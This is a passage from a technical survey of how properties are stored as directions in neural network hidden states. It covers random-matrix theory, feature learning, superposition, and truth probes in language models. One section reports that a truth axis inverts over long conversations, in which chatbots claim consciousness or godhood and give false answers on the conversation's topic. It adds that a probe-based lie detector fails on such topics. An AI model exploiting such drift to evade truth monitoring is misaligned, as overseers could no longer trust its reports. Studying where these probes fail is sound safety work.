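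In *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, Wang, Wu and Fan (2024) analyzed how spiked data pass through a network with random weights. The number of spikes that come from the data never rises with depth, and neither does their alignment with the true class labels. Some activation functions (the nonlinear functions that neurons apply) produce spikes when the input has none. So in this model, if a signal grows stronger from layer to layer, training must have caused it.

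### Sampling error in a difference of means

A difference of means uses labels, so it doesn't have to compete with every direction in which noise might happen to be large, and it has no threshold. It does have sampling error. Suppose the true class averages are a distance Δ apart, and each entry of each state has noise of variance 1. With m examples per class, each entry of the estimated difference has an error variance of 2/m, so the squared length of the whole error is about 2d/m. In high dimensions, errors from separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true difference. Two independent estimates of the same direction therefore have a cosine of about

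Δ² / (Δ² + 2d/m)

With 32 examples per class, 4,096 dimensions and a gap of 16, Δ² and 2d/m both equal 256. The two estimates therefore have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction.

Either estimate would still classify new states almost without error, because the class averages are about 11 standard deviations apart along each one. This example has exactly one direction, and the estimates differ because there is too little data. Someone who saw only two excellent probes with a cosine of 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the model stores the property in two different ways. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take 288 examples per class. The same caution applies to cosines between refusal directions estimated from different sets of prompts.

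Unequal noise makes the comparison less predictable. If the total noise stays the same but has a participation ratio of 4, it effectively fills four dimensions instead of 4,096, and the errors of the two estimates are no longer reliably perpendicular. The dot product of the errors has a standard deviation of 128 instead of 4, which is enough to move the cosine between the estimates from 0.5 to roughly 0.25 or 0.75 by chance. A useful baseline for comparing directions from different datasets is the agreement between directions fitted to two random halves of one dataset.

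### One gradient step moves hidden states along one direction

The spiked model takes the signal direction as given. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) showed how training can create one. The network has a single hidden layer of N neurons. Neuron i computes σ(wᵢ · x) from the input x, where wᵢ is the neuron's weight vector and σ is the activation function. A second weight, aᵢ, scales its contribution to the network's output. All the weights start out random. Training then holds the aᵢ fixed and updates the wᵢ with one step of gradient descent, which moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

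At the start the network's output is close to zero, so its error on each example is roughly the label y. The gradient for neuron i is then the average, over the training examples, of

y aᵢ σ′(wᵢ · x) x

The slope σ′ differs between neurons and examples, but replacing it with its average value μ₁ gives aᵢμ₁u, where u is the average of yx over the examples. Every neuron's weights then move along the same vector u, by an amount proportional to aᵢ. The change in the whole weight matrix therefore has rank one, apart from a remainder whose relative size shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

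The vector u is familiar. If the labels are 1 and −1 in equal numbers, u is half the difference of means of the inputs. And for a step size η, the change in what the neurons receive from an input x is

η μ₁ (u · x) a

where a is the list of all the aᵢ. This is one number multiplied by a fixed vector. So the step shifts every hidden state (before the activation function) along the single direction a, by an amount that depends on the input's position along u.

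Here too, the new direction is visible only above a threshold, because the random starting weights act as noise. In the simplest case, the activation function and the target are both linear with slope 1, there are four examples per input dimension, and there are as many neurons as input dimensions. For this case, the formula from Ba and colleagues gives no spike for step sizes below about 0.89. At a step size of 2, the leading singular vector of the weights has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction. Unlimited data would raise the cosine only to 0.87, because the random starting weights would remain.

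The step size also determines what the network can do with the direction. If η stays fixed while the network gets wider, the hidden layer improves but can't beat the best linear prediction from the input, whereas it can for some targets if η grows like √N. In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) studied this larger step by replacing the trained weights with a random matrix plus one spike. They found that the network can learn nonlinear functions of the input's position along the spike but only linear functions of everything perpendicular to it. Part of their derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't rigorous, though their simulations match it closely. In one simulation, the target was a smooth S-shaped function of a single direction. The network could only fit a straight line to it without the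 gradient step, but reproduced the curve after a step that used 2.5 examples per input dimension.

### A second step can add several directions

Real training takes many steps, and the rank-one result doesn't survive even the second. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analysed two steps whose sizes grow with the number of neurons as

η₁ ≈ N^α₁ and η₂ ≈ N^α₂

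Both exponents lie between 0 and 1/2. An exponent of 0 means the step stays the same size as the network gets wider. At 1/2, a step changes a typical weight by about as much as its starting value.

After the first step, each neuron's input contains an extra term proportional to aᵢ(u · x). The slope σ′ in the second gradient therefore depends on this term, and expanding it in powers gives a series of rank-one matrices. The matrix for power k points along its own input direction, the average of y(u · x)ᵏx, and its size is about

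N raised to the power α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)

It stands out from the random starting weights only if that exponent is not negative. So the number of new matrices that matter, beyond the k = 0 one that resembles the first step, is

⌊α₂ / (1/2 − α₁)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 0.2 this is zero, and the second step adds nothing that a larger first step couldn't have done.

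Moniri and Hassani ran a simulation with α₁ = 0.3, α₂ = 0.4 and 20,000 neurons, so the step sizes were about 20 and 53. The formula gives 0.4/0.2 = 2. The first-layer weights had one outlying singular value after the first step and two after the second. The second step gave two instead of three because the network used the tanh activation function, whose symmetry makes the k = 1 term vanish and leaves only k = 0 and k = 2.

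The target in this simulation was z³ − 3z, where z is the input's position along one hidden direction. This function has no linear part, because the average of z(z³ − 3z) is zero for normally distributed z. The vector u from the first step is therefore pure noise with respect to the target. The theory shows that a second step on fresh examples can't find the target direction either.

Training can find the target direction if it reuses the same examples. The vector u is an average that includes each example's own yx, so u · x for a training example contains a trace of that example's label. The k = 2 direction, which weights the inputs by y(u · x)², then contains a contribution from y³, which does have a linear part. In the simulation, the singular vector for the second largest outlier aligned with the target when the batch was reused, and nothing aligned when the batch was fresh. The largest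 outlier corresponded to the uninformative u both times, so ranking directions by size would have picked the wrong one.

These results assume normally distributed inputs with no structure of their own, a single hidden layer, a frozen second layer, and one or two very large training steps. Language models have dozens of layers, all trained together over many steps, so the theory is best read as an account of how training begins. It makes a dominant direction plausible after a brief update, but gives no reason to expect only one after a long training run.

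### Two classes need one dimension

When a classifier keeps training long after it stops making errors, the hidden states in its last layer often settle into a very regular pattern called neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists its properties: the states in each class shrink towards their average, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart once centred, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with them.

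Such a pattern makes sense because the usual loss keeps falling as the correct class's score pulls further ahead of the others. If the states can't grow without limit, the best arrangement puts each class at one point and spreads the points as widely as possible. Suppose K centred class averages have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c

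This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). At that value the sum is zero, so the averages satisfy one linear relation and span K − 1 dimensions.

Two classes sit at opposite ends of a line, so the first principal component holds all of the variance and coincides with both the difference of means and the classifier's direction. This is the strongest prediction of a single direction in any of these models, but it holds only for two classes. Three classes form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and if they are equally common, each of two components holds half of the variance. Ten equally common classes spread the variance equally over nine components.

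Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class per token, but it breaks all four of the conditions under which neural collapse usually appears:

- The number of classes should be at most d + 1. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, far more than the entries in their hidden states.
- The classes should be equally common. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, the average token appears about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
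- The same input should always have the same label. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories start with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma.
- Training should continue past zero error. Most language models see their data only a few times, and ambiguous text makes zero error impossible anyway.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on these stories. The models had up to 205 million parameters and hidden states of 64 to 1,024 entries. Larger models and longer training produced some of the pattern. States that preceded the same token clustered more tightly, and the averages for different tokens moved towards an even spread over a sphere, which uses every available dimension. The averages can't form the ideal arrangement because 29,233 tokens are too many for at most 1,024 dimensions. The classifier's vectors did not become more aligned with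 the averages.

Neural collapse gives no reason to expect one direction in a general language model. A model fine-tuned on balanced yes-or-no labels until it makes no mistakes is much closer to what the theory assumes, so a single direction in its last layer would be unsurprising.

### Why a yes-or-no concept might get a constant direction

Language models aren't trained on labels such as "female" or "French", so something else must explain why these concepts seem to have directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model in which text reflects a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts. Each token corresponds to one combination of concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The language model maps the context to a state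 f and each token t to an output vector g(t), and learns to match the probabilities of the next token.

As in the last layer of a real model, the log of the odds between "queen" and "king" is the dot product of f with g(queen) − g(king). If gender is independent of all the other concepts, any context that leaves gender open gives the same odds for "queen" over "king" as for "woman" over "man". The differences g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) therefore have the same dot product with the state of each such context. This means they have the same projection onto the space those states span, so the step from male to female is constant, apart from a component that doesn't affect the odds in any of these contexts.

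That argument needs independence, and real concepts are rarely independent. The more general argument of Jiang and colleagues concerns contexts that do settle gender. After a context about a woman, "king" should have a probability near zero, and after one about a man, "queen" should. Let f₁ and f₀ be the states for the two kinds of context, and let Δ be the difference between the output vectors of one female–male pair. The part of the loss that concerns this pair is roughly

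e^(−Δ · f₁) + e^(Δ · f₀)

This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making Δ longer. Earlier work on such losses showed that Δ turns towards the direction that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin. If f₁ and f₀ are equally long, that is the direction of f₁ − f₀. This direction doesn't depend on the word pair, so the differences for all pairs turn towards it. If the context states are also trained, f₁ − f₀ and Δ align with each other under suitable starting conditions.

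The proof covers only this part of the training problem, but simulations of the full problem gave the same result. With three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or higher, both among output vectors and among context states.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for the same alignment in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They defined 27 concepts by pairs of tokens. The differences between paired tokens pointed in related directions within a concept and were nearly perpendicular across concepts. To test the link between context states and output vectors, they averaged the difference between the states for passages in two languages and compared it with the directions of the 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference had its highest cosines with related concepts.

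The experiment supports the predicted ranking, since matching concepts scored higher than unrelated ones. But the cosines were lower than in the simulations, so it supports a shared tendency more than a constant direction. Jiang and colleagues regard the result as strong validation of the theory, though they suggest that abstract concepts may not be one-dimensional.

The assumption that each token corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts is plainly false: "bank" has several meanings, and a speaker's intention may leave no trace in any single word. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, replaced it with a weaker one. Under their conditions the final hidden state is approximately

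A · (the log probabilities of every combination of concepts, given the context) + b

for a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. The columns of A add up to zero. If the concepts are also independent once the context is known, it follows that a yes-or-no concept contributes one fixed direction, and the state's position along it is the log of the odds that the concept is present. A concept with K possible values can take up K − 1 directions, the same number as in neural collapse. The theory also has no quarrel with concepts that form a curve, such as the months, whose circle other researchers have derived from word statistics.

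*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) studies models that give identical next-token probabilities in every context. If the states and output vectors of two such models both fill a space of the same dimension, an invertible linear map connects one model's states to the other's. Parallel differences between states stay parallel under this map, so either both models have a constant gender direction or neither does. But the map can change angles and variances. Without the condition on dimensions, even parallel differences can be distorted in components that don't affect the output. So next-token training may explain why a concept has a direction without determining how much variance lies along it or its cosine with another concept's direction.

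### More features than dimensions

The latent-variable models give each concept its own direction but do not specify how many concepts fit. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues show when a network uses superposition to represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

Their network squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the list as

ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

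where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, the network keeps the d most important features and drops the rest, much like principal component analysis. With the ReLU, the result depends on how rare the features are. When all of them are active all the time, the network still keeps only d. As they become rarer it stores additional ones, at first in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions.

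A network can store two features, x₁ and x₂, in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂ and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, it recovers both values exactly. But if x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the network returns 0.3 and 0. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only one in 10,000 inputs, and the average squared error is about a hundredth of what it would be if the network stored only one feature. If both are always active, storing only one gives a lower error. A single direction can therefore hold two unrelated properties, one at each end, and a researcher who tests only one end would miss the second.

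A ReLU is essential here. A linear probe for x₁ that reads h directly would report −0.5 whenever x₂ alone is 0.5. This points to a distinction that the slogan "features are directions" hides: a network can store features linearly without a linear probe being able to read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* turns this into a difference in capacity. Suppose a network stores m possible features linearly, and at most k of them are active at once. If any method of reading is allowed, the number of dimensions needed grows like

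k log(m/k)

If each feature must be readable with a linear probe, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and that number can't be reduced by more than a factor of about log k.

The square comes from interference. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between their directions. To keep the total error below ε in the worst case, each overlap must stay below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so d has to grow like k²/ε², with an extra factor of log m because every pair among the m features must meet this limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that no other arrangement does much better, using a theorem that a matrix close to the identity must have high rank. If d is too small, some probe must overlap noticeably with many other features, and those errors can add up. Giving the probe a threshold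 or an activation function doesn't help much.

With about 23,000 dimensions, their construction guarantees an error below 0.5, which is enough to tell 0 from 1, for a million features with ten active at once. Increasing the number of features to a billion requires only 50% more dimensions, while increasing the number of active features from ten to twenty requires four times as many. A hidden state can therefore have directions for an enormous number of properties, provided that very few are active at once.

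The guarantee covers every possible combination of active features, which is much stricter than a network needs. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and ten active features, the typical error is only about 0.05. The assumption that a text has a definite list of features, most of them exactly zero, is harder to accept, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Elhage and colleagues also warned that it is very unclear how far results from their small networks generalize to real ones.

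The capacity results also allow a feature's storage vector to differ from the vector that reads it, as long as each reading vector is nearly perpendicular to the storage vectors of all the other features. Take a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one for each feature. Add 3p to every storage vector and 3q to every reading vector, where p and q are shared unit vectors nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else. Any two storage vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two reading vectors, while a feature's own storage and reading vectors have a cosine of about 0.1. With slightly more dimensions, linear probes still read every feature accurately. In such a network, a perfect probe would be almost useless as a vector to add to the hidden state, and a high cosine between two concepts' storage vectors would not indicate whether the network confuses them. This arrangement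 depends on long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the reading errors are small, each feature's storage and reading directions must nearly coincide, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

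## Reading a property from one direction: the case of truth

Truth is a convenient property to look for in hidden states because anyone can write thousands of simple statements and check the labels. Since 2023, several groups have fitted directions that separate true statements from false ones, often almost perfectly. Others have since found sentences, tasks and conversations in which such directions fail or even get true and false backwards. To compare these results, we need to know how each group found its direction and how strictly they tested it.

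### Three ways to find a direction

The logistic probe and the difference of means both use labels, but they can give different directions for the same states. Suppose each state has two entries and

h = τt + zf, with t = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8)

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and z is the strength of a feature unrelated to truth. That feature's direction f isn't perpendicular to the truth direction t.

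If z has the same average for true and false statements, the difference of means is exactly 2t, which has the right direction but is an imperfect classifier. The score h · t equals τ + 0.6z, so a false statement with z above 1.67 is classified as true. A logistic probe avoids these errors by learning w = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to f. Its score is 0.8τ for any z, so it classifies every statement correctly, but its cosine with t is only 0.8.

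Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used an example of this kind to argue for the difference of means. They also proved that if both classes have the same covariance and data are unlimited, the logistic probe finds the direction of Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the states around their own class averages. So a logistic probe assumes only that some weighted sum of the entries separates the labels, and it will use any entry that helps. The difference of means assumes that everything except truth averages out between the two classes.

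The third method starts from pairs. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes most of what the sentences share. Stack the differences d₁, d₂, … as the rows of a matrix. Its leading singular vector is the unit vector v that makes

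(d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + …

as large as possible. Swapping the two sentences of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, and the square stays the same. Someone could therefore scramble which sentence of each pair counts as true, and the method would return the same axis. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the axis means "true", which is a single choice for the whole dataset.

If two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the leading singular vector is (1, 0), and the average difference, (2, 0), points the same way. If we swap the two members of the second pair, its difference becomes (−2, 1). The singular vector is still (1, 0), but the average is now (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it.

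The method requires some supervision, since somebody had to write one true and one false sentence for each pair. It also assumes that truth is the largest difference within the pairs. If something else differs more, the method returns that instead.

### Safeguards against a flattering score

The two sentences in a pair share a subject and most of their words, so fitting a direction on one and scoring the other does not really test it on new material. Vicidomini therefore splits the data by pair, fitting the direction on four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, split by question for the same reason, so that no question appears in both the fitting and test sets.

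Picking the best-scoring layer can also inflate the score. A model with 28 layers has 29 sets of vectors to test, counting the input vectors, and the best of 29 scores will usually be better than chance even if no layer contains information about truth. Choosing the layer using only training data avoids this. Cho and colleagues checked the size of the bias with nested splits, using inner splits to choose the layer and the number of dimensions, and outer splits to compute the score. This changed the result by 0.005 in one model and 0.026 in another, so the bias was small in their case.

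A permutation null measures how much the search itself contributes. Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within each pair, reran everything including the search over layers, and recorded the best held-out AUC. With 45 pairs, the scrambled runs averaged 0.588 instead of 0.5, and one in twenty exceeded 0.664. The real labels gave 0.938. For B scrambled runs, of which k do at least as well as the real one, the estimated p-value is

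(1 + k) / (B + 1)

Here B was 200 and k was 0, so p was about 0.005, the smallest value that 200 runs can produce.

This rules out luck, but a probe can also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything or because it detects something that correlates with truth. Control tasks test for these problems. In the simplest kind, researchers train the same type of probe on arbitrary labels and see whether it does as well. Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, applied a related control to models that turn sentences into vectors. The property studied, a scale from despair to unity devised by Zhao, is speculative, but the control is sound. Removing the fitted direction lowered the variance that a new regression could explain by 11 to 15 percentage points, while removing a direction fitted to scrambled scores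 made no difference.

A more demanding control uses likelihood as a rival property, since true sentences are often also likely. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims. These probes did well at telling true from false Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth correlated at 0.95. They did worse than chance on sets where the correlation was negative, such as statements that a city is *not* in some country. The models' hidden states therefore held information about truth that a likelihood probe could not account for.

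### First a line, then a plane

Marks and Tegmark studied three LLaMA-2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, using simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. They read the hidden state at the full stop ending each statement. In the two larger models, true and false statements on the same topic separated visibly along the first two principal components. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", were more than 95% accurate on the translations. This was good evidence that a single direction can separate true from false statements across many topics.

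Negated statements made it harder to read truth from a single direction. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that an earlier truth classifier failed on them. Marks and Tegmark later found that, at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis for statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the axis for the same statements with "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. They described the state of a statement as approximately

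h = μ + τg + τpq

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 or −1 for true or false, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction. The vector q is sensitive to polarity: it points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

For affirmative statements, then, truth lies along g + q, and for negated ones along g − q. The dot product of these two axes is

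(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

So an axis fitted only on affirmative statements also separates true negated statements from false ones if g is longer than q. It can't separate them if g and q are equally long, and it reverses them if q is longer. Fitting on equal numbers of both kinds of statement cancels q and leaves g. A detector that Bürger and colleagues built on these two directions correctly classified 94% of simple statements. The plane spanned by the two directions also sufficed for statements joined by "and" or "or", and it appeared in several model families.

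Bürger and colleagues studied only the twelfth layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi repeated the measurement at every layer of a closely related model. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one.

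A probe trained on affirmative statements accordingly ranked negated ones almost perfectly in the wrong order in layers 4 to 10 (AUC near zero), but it worked well on both in later layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2, where the two axes started out opposite, became perpendicular and finally aligned. The formula predicts this progression if g grows relative to q from layer to layer. The plane thus looks more like a stage in the computation than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

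In Vicidomini's results for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the early stage persists halfway up the network. At layer 14 of 28, an axis fitted on affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated axes had a cosine of −0.415. If they are about equally long, q is about one and a half times as long as g.

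This also reveals a weakness of the singular-vector method. When a set contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, the differences are proportional to g + q or g − q, with arbitrary signs. The cross terms cancel when we square and add, leaving one contribution along g and another along q, and the leading singular vector points along whichever is longer. In Vicidomini's experiment at layer 15, that vector had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one. Vicidomini presents this as a way to recover polarity without labelling it, but it also shows that the strongest axis of a set of true–false pairs is not necessarily a usable truth axis.

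### One axis against a full probe

Within affirmative sentences, we can ask how much of the readable truth signal one axis holds. Vicidomini compared the leading singular vector with a logistic probe on the whole hidden state, using held-out pairs at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Material | Pairs | AUC, one axis | AUC, full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
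| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could correctly complete the well-known facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. CounterFact is a large collection of facts, many of them obscure, such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. The model produced the right answer within eight tokens for 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts (32%), which is a lower limit on the share of these facts it has learned. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

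For well-known facts, a single axis does nearly as well as the full probe. On mixed material, it loses most of its value, while the full probe's score barely drops. This is probably because different kinds of fact have somewhat different axes, and a single axis has to be a compromise between them. Adding the second singular vector raised the score on mixed material only from 0.638 to 0.651, so most of the missing information isn't in the next-largest direction.

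The evidence is weak for Vicidomini's further conclusion that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less. The increase from 0.051 to 0.062 is smaller than the sampling error of 0.022 that Vicidomini gives for 250 pairs. Vicidomini also tested 13 other models and reports that, within each family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises, but the figures do not support this. In the Granite family, the gap was 0.144 in the model that completed 26% of the prompts and 0.150 in the one that completed 34%. In Gemma 2, the instruction-tuned version completed slightly fewer prompts than the base version, yet its gap was 0.007, compared with 0.098 for the base version.

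The results better fit a simpler relation, in which models that complete more of the prompts have a higher single-axis AUC. This held across the five Qwen models, where the AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.844, and within the Llama 3.2 and Granite pairs, but again not for Gemma. What a model knows therefore seems to affect how well one axis separates true from false, but it is unclear whether it affects how many dimensions the separation needs. All 14 models are small, with roughly half a billion to three billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes generalize better in larger models, so these numbers may not apply to the systems most people use.

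Ending each sentence with a full stop changed the apparent dimension of truth. Vicidomini reads the hidden state at the last token. With a full stop, that token is the same in both sentences of a pair, so the two states are identical before the first layer and AUC is exactly 0.5. Any difference in later layers must come from earlier words. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer itself, "star" in one sentence and "planet" in the other, so the difference between the states also includes the difference between the two words.

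Dropping the full stop shrank the average gap between axis and probe from 0.094 to 0.016 in six models. The gap was zero in one model, and in another the axis did slightly better than the probe. Used alone, this version would have suggested that truth is one-dimensional in every model. Vicidomini attributes the result to the answer word, whose identity lies along one direction of the input vectors. In support of this, AUC averaged 0.534 before the first layer had done any computation. Marks and Tegmark noticed a similar effect when they read the final word instead of the full stop. The top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

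An AUC of 0.534 is only slightly above chance, however, so word identity may not be the whole explanation. The model might also represent whether the answer is true in fewer dimensions at the answer word, with only part of that information reaching later tokens. Either way, the number of dimensions depends on the position at which the hidden state is read.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

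Reading truth from a single axis assumes that falsehood is its exact opposite. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) questioned this assumption in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. In addition to true and false statements, the study used statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained one probe to separate true statements from the rest and another to separate false statements from the rest.

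The two probe directions would have an effective rank of 1 if they were exact opposites and 2 if they were perpendicular. The measured values were 1.73 for a standard probe that read the last token and 1.93 for a new probe that searched every token for the signal. The new probe also transferred better to other topics. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not represent true and false as simple opposites.

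Part of this result follows from having a third class. Suppose true statements sit at t, false ones at −t and invented ones at n, where n is as long as t and perpendicular to it, and all three are equally common. True and false are then opposites. The average true state minus the average of the rest is 1.5t − 0.5n, and for false statements it is −1.5t − 0.5n. These two directions have a cosine of −0.8 instead of −1 because both also have to point away from the invented statements. The effective rank therefore shows that sorting statements into three classes takes about two dimensions, as we would expect from neural collapse, but not that true and false are on different axes when only those two are compared.

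Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified statements about invented subjects as true or false with high confidence. We also can't tell from a score in the middle of a truth axis whether the model is uncertain or its training data didn't cover the subject.

### Correct answers, and transfer between tasks

Cho and colleagues studied correct and incorrect answers to questions, rather than free-standing statements, in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main data came from TruthfulQA. They used partial least squares, which picks directions one at a time by how strongly they covary with the label. The first direction is the difference of means, up to a rescaling of the entries.

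Every model scored best with two to eight dimensions and got worse as more were added. The first dimension alone gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.93, and using the best number of dimensions added only 0.02 to 0.07. Within the chosen subspace, assigning each example to the class with the nearer average worked about as well as a trained probe. In the smallest GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the full data.

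In the same small GPT-2, a probe on the complete hidden state reached 0.80, while the best subspace reached 0.76. Cho and colleagues' reading of the later decline, that the remaining directions contain nothing useful about correctness, is therefore too strong. The range of two to eight is better read as the number of dimensions this method can use with a limited set of labels.

Answer length alone predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.54, so the probes were not simply picking up length. They also picked up information that was missing from the models' output probabilities. When Cho and colleagues used those probabilities to estimate correctness on TruthfulQA, where models confidently repeat popular errors, they got AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64. On ordinary questions, the probabilities worked about as well as the probes.

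Truth could be read accurately from a single direction within a dataset, but that direction often failed on other datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average on three other datasets. On another, HaluEval, they scored below 0.5 in every case, although a direction fitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had a cosine similarity of 0.08. Training on several datasets together raised the average score on an unseen one to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models with at least a billion parameters, but it hardly helped the GPT-2 models. Since all the larger models were also instruction-tuned, it isn't clear whether size or instruction tuning made the difference.

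Poulis and colleagues found similar limits with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Truth was therefore still readable from the longer lists, but along a different direction. The longer statements were also harder, so length may account for some of the loss.

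When Poulis and colleagues put the short instruction "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without it. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause, because directions fitted under differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another.

### Drift during a conversation

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the text and then tested the direction on other short texts. A chatbot's hidden states also depend on everything earlier in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how this affects a truth direction, mainly in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters.

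The experiment used yes-or-no questions with known answers. For each question, the hidden state was recorded at the word "Yes" or "No", once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. A logistic regression on these states gave a factuality axis. The wrong answer's score on this axis was subtracted from the right answer's for each question, and the differences were added up. The total is positive if right answers score higher overall and negative if wrong answers do.

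In the first test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The total became negative. So the axis had tracked something closer to the appropriate answer at that moment than to truth itself, though in ordinary use the appropriate answer is nearly always the true one. They then fitted a new axis on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it would have to separate true from false under both conditions.

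This sturdier axis still inverted in two longer conversations. One was a published dialogue in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as conscious. In the other, a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by declaring itself a god. Correct answers to questions about the conversation's topic moved to the incorrect side of the axis, but correct answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, did not, so the axis had not simply rotated for the whole network. The model's own answers also changed. In the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

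Other variations suggest that the role matters more than the content. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they are conscious, the scores swung with each change of speaker. Science-fiction stories on comparable themes had much less effect. It made little difference whether Gemma had produced the conversation or the researchers had replayed someone else's. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the direction was less stable in the larger versions.

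Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most of them extreme, and the right answers to questions about machine consciousness are open to dispute. The chakra questions have less disputable answers and gave the same result. A lie detector based on a fixed truth axis would therefore be least reliable on topics where a conversation has misled the model.

A toy model makes such dependence on context less surprising. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), each text consists of two statements, both correct in some texts and both random in the rest, so the second is easier to predict when the first is correct. The one-layer network learns weights that make the first statement's subject and attribute cancel if they match. If they don't match, a remainder makes the state longer. Rescaling the state to a standard length then shrinks everything else in it,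 including the prediction for the second statement. The truth signal is useful here because it indicates how reliable the rest of the text is likely to be, so it ought to change with the text.

### A readable property may be unused

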